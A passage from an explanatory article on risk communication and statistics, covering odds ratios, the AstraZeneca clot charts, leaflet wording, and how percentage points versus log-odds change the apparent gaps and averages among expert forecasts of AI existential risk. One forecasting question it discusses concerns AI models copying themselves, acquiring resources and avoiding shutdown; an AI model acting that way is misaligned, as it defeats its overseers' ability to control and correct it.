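| 50% | 66.7% | 1.33 | 100% |

For the pill, twice the risk and twice the odds are practically the same. But at a baseline risk of 20%, a reader who mistakes an odds ratio of 2 for a relative risk will expect a risk of 40% instead of 33%. At a baseline of 50%, they will expect 100% instead of 67%. *From Effect Sizes to Clinical Probabilities* (2026) warns of this exaggeration. It also notes that an odds ratio works much like a likelihood ratio, with the control group's risk as the prior.

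Odds are useful to doctors when evidence comes in stages. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer give the example of 1,000 women who have a mammogram, 8 of whom have breast cancer. About 7 of the 8 test positive, and so do about 69 of the 992 healthy women, so only 7 of the 76 women with a positive result (9%) have cancer. Doctors are much more likely to work this out correctly from counts of people than from conditional probabilities.

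Adding a second test means redoing the counts, but updating the odds takes only one more multiplication. The positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of about 13, because 90% of women with cancer test positive, compared with 7% of women without it. A second positive result of the same strength, if independent, would raise the probability of cancer from 9% to about 57%. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial, found that counts worked well for single tests but that odds and likelihood ratios worked better for tests in sequence.

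### The AstraZeneca charts

In spring 2021, regulators found a possible link between AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and a rare, sometimes fatal type of blood clot. A relative risk would have been little use here. Alexandra Freeman, who directed Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, explains in The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) that, as far as she knew, the chance of this clot without a trigger is essentially zero. Dividing by a number that small would have produced an enormous relative risk even though the clots were very rare.

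People deciding whether to have the vaccine also needed to know what it would protect them from. The Winton Centre therefore drew charts with clots on one side and intensive-care admissions prevented by the vaccine on the other. Freeman's team chose intensive care because they thought it would feel about as serious as a clot that can kill or disable. Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) gives these figures per 100,000 people, with benefits counted over 16 weeks:

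| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

Low exposure meant 2 infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the British rate in March 2021. High exposure was ten times that, roughly the rate at the peak of the second wave.

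The charts showed more harm than benefit only for people in their twenties at low exposure, which an average over all ages would have hidden. On 7 April 2021, Britain's vaccine committee, the JCVI, advised offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine where possible. England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, used a version of the charts to explain the decision on television.

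The choice of 16 weeks affects that comparison, because the vaccine carries its clotting risk once while its benefit grows for as long as protection lasts. If exposure stayed constant, the benefit for people in their twenties would exceed the harm after about 22 weeks. The charts also left out the benefits of preventing milder illness and long COVID and of protecting other people. But someone who could get an equally good vaccine without the clotting risk had little reason to accept any such risk.

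JCVI (2021) also noted a "high level of uncertainty" in the clot rates for each age group, because there had been few cases. A month later, the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) updated the charts with cases reported up to 28 April.

### Denominators and numbers needed to treat

Every figure in the charts is out of 100,000. Schneider and colleagues advise against comparing risks in the 1-in-X format, because some readers see 1 in 700 as a larger risk than 1 in 500. In the pill table, the figures per 20,000 rise with the risk, while the values of X fall. Freeman also recommends making the denominator obvious, ideally with a picture that has one icon per person. Such a picture is hard to draw for 100,000 people, so she suggests comparing the group to a full football stadium, though she notes there is little evidence on how well this works.

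Doctors also use the number needed to treat, which is the number of people who must be treated for one of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the absolute difference in risk. If a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%, the difference is 0.01 and the number needed to treat is 100. The same calculation for a side effect gives the number needed to harm.

At low exposure, giving the AstraZeneca vaccine to about 125,000 people in their twenties would prevent one intensive-care admission, and giving it to about 91,000 would cause one clot. For people in their sixties, the numbers are about 7,100 and 500,000. These numbers are calculated from the absolute difference in risk, so they can't make a small benefit look large, as a relative risk can. But they have the same weakness as the 1-in-X format, which is that a larger number means a smaller effect.

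### Micromorts and risk ladders

Risks of death can be expressed in micromorts to avoid long strings of zeros. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, proposed the unit around 1980. A lifetime risk of 1 in 300,000 of dying by lightning is 3.3 micromorts. If 1% of a population dies each year, its members face an average of about 27 micromorts a day. Small independent risks can be added, so ten trips at 5 micromorts each carry a total risk of about 50 micromorts.

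The unit makes it easy to compare unrelated activities, and a risk ladder shows such comparisons in a picture. Freeman doubts that they help when the events have only their probability in common. A lottery win and a death evoke such different feelings that the chance of one doesn't help anyone judge the other. Even two causes of death can feel different if people choose one and have the other imposed on them.

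Such comparisons were nevertheless common during the pandemic. Schneider and colleagues found the phrase "struck by lightning" in 136 British news articles that mentioned COVID-19 vaccines. They suspect the aim was to make the side effects seem acceptable. Freeman writes that attempts to persuade people in this way have often, if not always, failed.

She recommends comparing the same person's risk with and without a treatment. If that isn't possible, a communicator can compare two people's risk of the same thing, or find another outcome that feels similar, as the Winton Centre did with intensive care. A risk ladder can follow this advice by showing one hazard at different times. For L'Aquila, it could have shown the region's normal earthquake risk near the bottom and the raised risk at the time much higher up.

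### What "rare" means on a medicine leaflet

Medicine leaflets in the European Union describe the frequency of side effects with standard words. In Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, a review of ten trials, people who read only the word gave much higher estimates than people who read a number:

| Label | Official meaning | Average rise in estimates, in percentage points |
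|---|---|---|
| Very common | at least 1 in 10 | 31.5 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 35.4 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 11.2 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |
| Very rare | less than 1 in 10,000 | no pooled figure |

*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a more recent review by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18.0% on average, at least 180 times the official meaning. Those who read the number instead put it at 2.1% on average, still far too high. For "common" side effects, the average estimates were 34.2% from the word and 8.1% from the number.

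The mismatch also appears when people are given the number and choose the word. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants called a frequency of 1 in 200 "common", although the official word is "uncommon". Different words probably wouldn't solve the problem. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean 9.9% and "rarely" to mean 7.5%.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now asks companies to give both a word and a number for how often a side effect occurs. Its draft leaflet template, on which it consulted in 2025, has phrases such as "Rare: may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people". The draft rules out "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10" because readers in tests didn't understand two-ended ranges. In July 2026, EMA's *Product-information (QRD) templates* still listed version 10.4 as the template to follow.

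Adding a number to a verbal description of risk helps people interpret it, but adding a verbal label to a number can make their estimates worse. Schneider and colleagues recommend combining words and numbers, partly because people interpreted the UN climate panel's reports more accurately when each verbal term came with its number. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding a label to a number raised estimates for every side effect tested, and the increase was significant for four of them.

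### Applying the rules to an AI estimate

Some of these rules work for the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, which is already an absolute risk. A writer can add that it leaves a 95% chance of avoiding that outcome, and can compare it with another estimate using the same denominator. The researchers' estimate is 500 in 10,000, compared with 12 in 10,000 for the skeptical group in the adversarial collaboration, although the two questions were not identical. The question the researchers answered had no deadline, which would be a serious omission in a drug study, but a new survey could add one.

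The case for leaving out verbal labels is even stronger for catastrophic risks than for medicines. A side effect with a 5% probability is "common" on a European leaflet, but the same probability is "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale and in the Harvard survey's list of answers.

The rule about saying which group a percentage refers to fails completely when the risk is extinction from AI. A 30% chance of rain means that rain would fall on 30 out of 100 days like tomorrow, though Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer note that some people take it to mean rain over 30% of the area, and others rain for 30% of the time. Forecasters can check the forecast against records of similar days. There are no similar planets to count, so a writer on AI can only explain what a 5% chance of extinction doesn't mean, such as that 5% of people will die or that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

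The number needed to treat is unhelpful here for the same reason. If a policy lowered the risk from 5% to 4%, the number would be 100, but nobody can apply the policy to 100 worlds and expect to save one. The number still correctly expresses a one-point difference, but without the meaning that makes it helpful to patients.

Micromorts can be calculated but leave out the most important feature of the risk. A 5% chance that everyone dies is 50,000 micromorts per person. So is the certainty that AI will kill a randomly chosen 5% of the world's 8 billion people, or 400 million. Humanity would recover from one of these disasters and not from the other. (The researchers' 5% also includes disempowerment without extinction, so their implied number of micromorts is lower.)

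The vaccine charts would be easier to imitate. An AI chart could replace the different exposure levels with separate estimates for a world with strict AI regulation and a world without it, and another column could show lives saved by AI in medicine. But the Winton Centre built its charts from counted clots and measured infection rates, and could correct them a month later when more cases came in. An AI chart would contain only people's judgments about extinction, which could not be corrected with case counts.

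Drug regulators sometimes have to rely on judgment too. *The statistical basis of public policy* imagines a chair of the Committee on Safety of Medicines who has four unpublished studies of the pill and cannot wait for more. It recommends showing how likely people think each possible size of the risk is, because reasonable people will disagree when the evidence is inconclusive. For the AI survey, that would mean publishing the full spread of answers alongside the 5%.

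## Differences between AI risk estimates, and their averages, on each scale

The choice of scale affects both how far apart survey respondents' AI risk estimates are and what their average is. One pair of estimates can be further apart than another in percentage points but closer in log-odds, and the same set of forecasts can average 12% or 1%, depending on the scale.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

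In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the project in which sceptics ended at 0.12% and concerned experts at 20%. They recruited 11 people for each side and had them debate for eight weeks, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The researchers defined an "existential catastrophe" as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

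| Median estimate | Start | End | Change in points | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −5.00 | −0.42 |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 | +0.26 |
| Gap, in points | 24.90 | 19.88 | −5.02 | |
| Gap, in bits | 8.38 | 7.70 | | −0.68 |

The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The concerned group moved 250 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points, but only 1.6 times as far in bits of log-odds. The debate was only partly responsible for this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously.

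The medians also don't show how much individual sceptics changed their minds. Some raised their estimates and others lowered them, so their median barely changed. Excluding one sceptic who had mistyped the first answer, the sceptics' estimates moved by an average of 0.25 percentage points, compared with 5 for the concerned group. But in log-odds the sceptics moved further, by an average of 1.4 bits compared with 0.4.

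The largest change in points came from a concerned participant who went from 60% to 30%, a change of 1.8 bits. One sceptic went from 0.000001% to 0.0001%, which is only about a ten-thousandth of a point but 6.6 bits. This sceptic saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and realised that the current forecast was therefore too low. They raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

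The scale also affects which questions the two groups seem to disagree about most:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Points apart | Bits apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 7.7 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 5.5 |
| AI has severe negative effects in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 0.6 |

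Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups were closer on the second question than on the first. That is true in log-odds, but they were further apart in percentage points. On the third question, which also counts a large fall in population or very low well-being, the gap in percentage points was half as large as on the first, and the gap in log-odds was almost zero.

On a scale from 0 to 100%, the sceptics (0.12%) and the concerned experts (20%) both seem to be near the bottom, far from someone who thinks doom is nearly certain. In log-odds, 20% is about as far from 0.12% (7.7 bits) as it is from 99% (8.6 bits), and the concerned experts are halfway between the sceptics and someone at 98.1%. The two people in Christiano's example, who started at 20% and 99%, disagreed by about as many bits as the two groups in this project.

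### How much the best crux would settle

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the lab. The Forecasting Research Institute says in its summary of the project that one of the top cruxes should close about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 point out of 20.

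That figure comes from one pair of participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose result was the median of all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.70 |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.28 |
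| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.20 |

A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They can converge only in the more likely case, in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. To get an average, the researchers needed a single probability for the finding, so they used the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives 22.2%.

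They did not measure the gap in points, though. They used the log score, which rates a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Their measure of disagreement adds together what Yael would gain on average by switching to Blake's forecast if Blake is right, and what Blake would gain by switching to Yael's if Yael is right. For two probabilities $a$ and $b$, most of the terms cancel and leave

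$$D = (a-b)\,\bigl(L(a)-L(b)\bigr)$$

The study's measure is therefore the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. Here are the results for Blake and Yael on all three measures:

| Measure | Gap now | Expected gap after the answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 22.70 | 21.66 | 4.6% |
| Log-odds (bits) | 7.21 | 7.09 | 1.7% |
| The study's measure | 1.64 | 1.55 | 5.3% |

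The study reports a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.22 points. The 1.22 appears to come from applying the percentage in the last row to the gap in points, which actually shrinks by 1.04. The error is small, but measuring disagreement in log-odds would have changed "5% of the disagreement" to under 2%.

The convergence in points also depends on using the compromise probability of 22.2% for a positive finding. Yael can't consistently expect her own estimate to fall on average. With her own 31.5% probability of a positive finding, she should expect the gap to stay at 22.70 points. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so Blake should expect the gap to shrink by 1.8 points. The study's figure of 1 point lies between these two expectations.

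Other cruxes would increase disagreement. The strongest was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates had halved. The median pair was Riley, at 30%, and Claire, at 0.0000001%. Neither answer would change Claire's estimate. Under the compromise probability, the likely answer is no, which would raise Riley's. The expected gap between them grows by nearly 10% when measured in percentage points but by only 0.6% in log-odds, because they are already almost 29 bits apart.

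### Measuring what a person would learn

The researchers also measured how much one person would learn from the answer to a crux. If the person's current probability is $p$, and the answer would change it to $q$, the gain in expected log score is

$$K(q,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The "value of information" is the average of this gain over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. In the study's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. A crux with a 35% chance of a positive answer would raise her estimate to 28% if the answer is positive and lower it to 15.7% if negative. With base-10 logarithms, its value is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux provides 2.1% of the maximum.

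Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because many participants were updating small probabilities, and a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often seems more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But their raw measure gives the change from 15% to 18% almost nine times the value of the change from 0.1% to 0.2%. In log-odds, the change from 0.1% to 0.2% is about three times as large as the other (1.00 bits against 0.31).

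Dividing by the maximum does give the result they wanted, because someone who starts at 0.1% is already nearly certain and has little left to learn. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% then comes to 4.9% of the maximum, and the change from 15% to 18% comes to 0.8%. In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) say they came to prefer this percentage because the raw values are hard to interpret.

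The comparison between the two groups depends on whether informativeness is measured in raw value or as a percentage of the maximum. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. In raw value, the concerned group's question was 40 times as informative to them as the sceptics' was to the sceptics, but as a percentage of the maximum it was only about twice as informative (2.43% against 1.15%).

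### The 2022 tournament and the spread within groups

The collaboration grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and AI experts gave estimates for three dates. These are the medians for human extinction caused by AI:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Points apart | Ratio | Bits apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 7.6 |
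| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 | 5.2 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 | 3.0 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates is about 130 times as large for 2100 as for 2030 in percentage points, but less than half as large in log-odds. Someone who wants to know which group understands AI better might therefore look at the earliest date, where the ratio between their odds is largest, although neither group expects extinction by then.

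For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the median estimates were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. In percentage points, this gap is almost four times as large as the one for extinction, but in bits of log-odds it is slightly smaller (2.6 against 3.0).

Estimates varied much more within each group than between the two groups' medians. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. An ordinary percentage chart hides most of this variation because half the answers are clumped below 0.38%. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, but two were far lower. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

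Seven of the 163 answers for 2100 were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. These respondents may have thought extinction impossible or rounded down a very small number. The difference between 0% and 1 in a million is negligible in percentage points but infinite in log-odds, so anyone who plots the answers on a logarithmic scale has to drop the zeros or replace them with a tiny number. Without the zeros, the middle 90% of answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, a range of 19 bits.

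### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks similar questions in regular waves through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, it asked experts about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

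| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rise in points | Ratio | Rise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 | 2.4 |

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. Rapid progress makes the most difference by 2100 in percentage points, but by 2030 in log-odds. Both results make sense, because a catastrophe before 2030 is very unlikely unless AI improves quickly, while a world with slow progress still has 70 years after 2030 in which AI could become dangerous.

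The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, which is higher than the 2026 panel's median even assuming rapid progress. The difference is 2 percentage points, or 0.3 bits. The two groups contained different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The panel's superforecasters were sometimes more worried than its experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. The superforecasters and experts are only 0.5 bits apart here. These two groups also both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

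*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the 241 language models that answered the AI researchers' survey question in November 2026 agreed with each other far more than the researchers had. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers, whose middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Whether the models' estimates are higher than the researchers' depends on which average is used. The models' median was 10%, twice the researchers' 5%, but their mean was 10.2%, well below the researchers' 16.2%. A minority of researchers gave very high answers, which raised the researchers' mean.

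More expensive models gave higher estimates. In a straight-line fit to the log-odds, the odds rose by 29% for each tenfold increase in price. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. This increase of 6.2 percentage points, or almost exactly one bit, corresponds to a price more than 500 times as high.

The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. They learned from much of the same text, including published expert surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. It would therefore be a mistake to treat their answers as 241 independent opinions.

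### Choosing a measure of distance

Percentage points are the right measure for expected loss. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the difference between 0.12% and 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths, and the difference between 20% and 99% is 6.3 billion. The concerned group's move from 25% to 20% lowered their estimate of the expected loss by 400 million deaths, while the sceptics' move raised theirs by 1.6 million. For someone deciding how much weight to give a catastrophe in a budget, the concerned group's change was 250 times as large as the sceptics'.

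The panel's figures also convert to expected deaths. The survey defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 800 million people, so the 8-point rise by 2100 adds at least 64 million expected deaths, and the 0.92-point rise by 2030 adds about 7 million. Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily save that many people, because the experts were comparing two possible worlds that may also differ in other ways, such as how well governments respond.

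Log-odds are the right scale for measuring evidence. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208, and moving someone from 20% to 99% takes a ratio of 396. These are equivalent to 2.3 and 2.6 independent test results, each ten times as probable if the danger is real. If two people started with the same prior and updated correctly, the gap between them in bits equals the difference in the total weight of the evidence they have seen. The groups in the collaboration shared their evidence and could summarise each other's arguments, so most of the 7.7-bit gap between them must come from different priors or from judging the same evidence differently.

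The study's measure, which multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log-odds, suits people who will be scored on their forecasts. On that measure, 20% and 99% are over four times as far apart as 0.12% and 20%. The measure doesn't translate simply into lives lost or strength of evidence, so a phrase like "5% of the disagreement" is easy to misread.

### Averaging in log-odds

The arithmetic mean of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is 10.1%. Averaging their log-odds instead, −9.70 and −2.00 bits, gives −5.85 bits, or 1.7%, which is about a sixth of the arithmetic mean. Averaging the log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds (multiplying the two odds and taking the square root).

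The choice matters even more for all 22 participants' final estimates:

| Average of the 22 final estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.9% |
| Median | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% |

Whether the sceptics became more worried overall depends on the choice of average. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their arithmetic mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, mostly because the most worried sceptic lowered their estimate from 3% to 2%. The geometric mean of their odds, with the typing mistake corrected, rose from 0.043% to 0.060%.

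Averaging log-odds has a mathematical advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose both groups see a result with a likelihood ratio of 10. The sceptics go from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned group from 20% to 71.4%. Someone could average the old estimates and then update the average, or let both groups update and then average the new estimates:

| | Average, then update | Update, then average |
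|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 52.8% | 36.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.8% | 14.8% |

With log-odds, it makes no difference whether we average the estimates before or after updating them, because the evidence adds 3.32 bits to both estimates and so to their average. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters only if the groups keep equal weight. The concerned group had thought the worrying result more likely than the sceptics did, so the result is also evidence that the concerned group is right. Bayes' rule raises their weight from 50% to 73%, and the average of the updated estimates is then 52.8%, the same as when we average first.

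Averaging log-odds also did well in tests. Ville Satopää and colleagues, using forecasts of world events from more than 1,300 people, got better results by averaging log-odds and then multiplying the average by a number greater than 1, which pushes the resulting probability away from 50%. This "extremising" helps because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. If two people start at even odds and each finds a different piece of evidence worth 2 bits, the average of their log-odds is 2 bits, but their combined evidence is worth 4.

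Forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts. In the two large comparisons he knew of, it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median.

Extremising could badly distort estimates of AI risk. The best multipliers Satopää and colleagues found ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. The smallest would change the 1.7% average to 0.9%, and the largest would change it to about 1 in 8 million. The method also assumes that everyone started from 50%, which few people would choose as the starting point for human extinction. The evidence for both methods comes mostly from questions about ordinary events that were settled fairly soon.

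Zeros cause a worse problem. If nine people say 1% and one says 0%, the arithmetic mean is 0.9%, but the geometric mean of the odds is zero. Replacing the zero with 1 in a million gives 0.40%, and replacing it with 1 in a quadrillion gives 0.05%. The AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so their average log-odds is undefined, because calculating it would mean adding minus infinity to plus infinity.

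### When to average the probabilities

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. In its example, one expert gives 1%, another gives 10%, and you don't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. If you think each expert has a 50% chance of being right, the rules of probability require 5.5%.

A more extreme example has two surveyors inspect a holiday rental. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and the other says 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 3 million, which would make the house safe enough to sleep in. But if the first surveyor has even a small chance of being right, the house is too dangerous to sleep in.

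Averaging log-odds can also produce risks for separate causes that don't add up to the total risk. Suppose AI could cause extinction through human misuse or through loss of control, but not both. One person gives misuse 10% and loss of control 0.1%, and another gives the reverse, so they agree that the total risk is 10.1%. Averaging their log-odds gives each cause 1.04%, which adds up to only 2.1%. With arithmetic means, each cause gets 5.05% and the total is still 10.1%.

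This argument became important for AI risk in 2022, when the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its probability estimates. One entry, *Dissolving AI Risk*, asked people for the probability of each step leading to a catastrophe from AI that humans cannot control. It then built many artificial forecasts by combining different people's answers for each step. The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

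Multiplying uncertain steps widens this gap. Suppose two people give 10% and 90% for each of three steps. Both kinds of average are 50% for any single step. Choosing one person's answer for each step and multiplying gives eight possible forecasts, from 0.1% to 72.9%. Their arithmetic mean is 12.5%, the same as multiplying three 50% steps together. The geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 3.2%, because seven of the eight forecasts include at least one 10% answer.

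An employee of the FTX Foundation objected with an example. You flip a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to use. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two don't add up to 100%.

This turned out to be an objection to something the essay hadn't done. It had averaged odds, and the geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is even odds, or 50%. The objector agreed that this was better and gave a lopsided example instead. You are equally likely to be in a game with a 1% chance of winning or one with a 49% chance, and you can take a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The true chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.0%, which would lead you to turn it down.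 (The objector put it at 9.85%, apparently reading odds of 0.0985 as a probability.)

The two sides nearly agreed on when each method applies. The objector accepted averaging log-odds to combine several people's estimates of the same quantity, but wanted the arithmetic mean for uncertainty about which kind of world we live in. Sevilla's advice made a similar exception for models whose assumptions can't all be true. The essay's author wasn't sure which case the artificial forecasts belonged to, and cared more about the full distribution. That distribution gave a 33% chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 1%, and an 8% chance that the risk is above 35%.

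The sceptics and the concerned experts look more like the surveyors than like two people who each hold half of the evidence. They had spent weeks exchanging arguments and still disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, and about whether the world usually changes too slowly for humanity to die out by 2100. Someone who thinks that one of these two outlooks must be roughly right should take an arithmetic mean, with more weight on the side they trust more. Giving the concerned group only a 10% chance of being right still produces an estimate of 2.1%, about 17 times the sceptics' figure. Averaging log-odds with the same weights would give 0.2%.

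## How far very small estimates can be trusted

In log-odds, the step from 1% to 0.1% is the same size as the step from 0.001% to 0.0001%, about 3.3 bits. If a forecaster revises an estimate by either step, the average of the forecasters' log-odds moves by the same amount. Treating the two changes equally makes sense only if forecasters can tell such small probabilities apart, which is very hard to test.

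### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments mostly use two scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of $p$ scores $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, and lower is better. The log score, which the adversarial collaboration used to measure disagreement, is $\log_2 p$ bits if the event happens and $\log_2(1-p)$ bits if it doesn't, and closer to zero is better. With either score, people who are sure of their probability do best on average by reporting it honestly.

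| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.0145 | −6.64 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | −0.0014 | −9.97 |
| Difference | 0.000099 | 0.0179 | 0.0131 | 3.32 |

When an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% beats one who said 1% by only 0.0001 on the Brier score. Lowering a forecast from 61% to 60% for such an event improves the score by more than 120 times as much.

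An average score can hide skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips scores better, at about 0.1.

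### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same list of questions about independent events. One always says 1%, the other always says 0.1%, and the truth is 0.1%. Each event that doesn't happen favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99, and each event that does happen favours the first by 10 to 1. On average, one question provides this much evidence for 0.1%:

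$$0.999\,\log_2\frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.001\,\log_2\frac{0.001}{0.01} \approx 0.0097 \text{ bits}$$

Evidence of 20 to 1 is 4.32 bits, which takes about 450 questions to reach, and even then the result depends on luck. There is a 64% chance that none of the 450 events happens, in which case the evidence is 59 to 1 in favour of 0.1%, and a 29% chance that exactly one happens, which reduces the ratio to about 6 to 1. In the remaining 8% of cases, two or more happen and the evidence favours the wrong forecaster.

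The same difference in log-odds becomes much harder to detect as the probabilities shrink:

| True probability | Other forecast | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 50% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 450 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 450,000 |

At one question a week, the second row would take more than eight years and the third more than 8,000.

Simulated worlds could supply questions faster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using them to give forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests language models in simulated worlds, selects its rare-event questions before drawing any outcomes, because scoring only the extreme events that happened would reward forecasters who exaggerate. The paper also warns that people or models whose probabilities are accurate overall may still be wrong about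 rare events.

### What rounding does to ordinary forecasts

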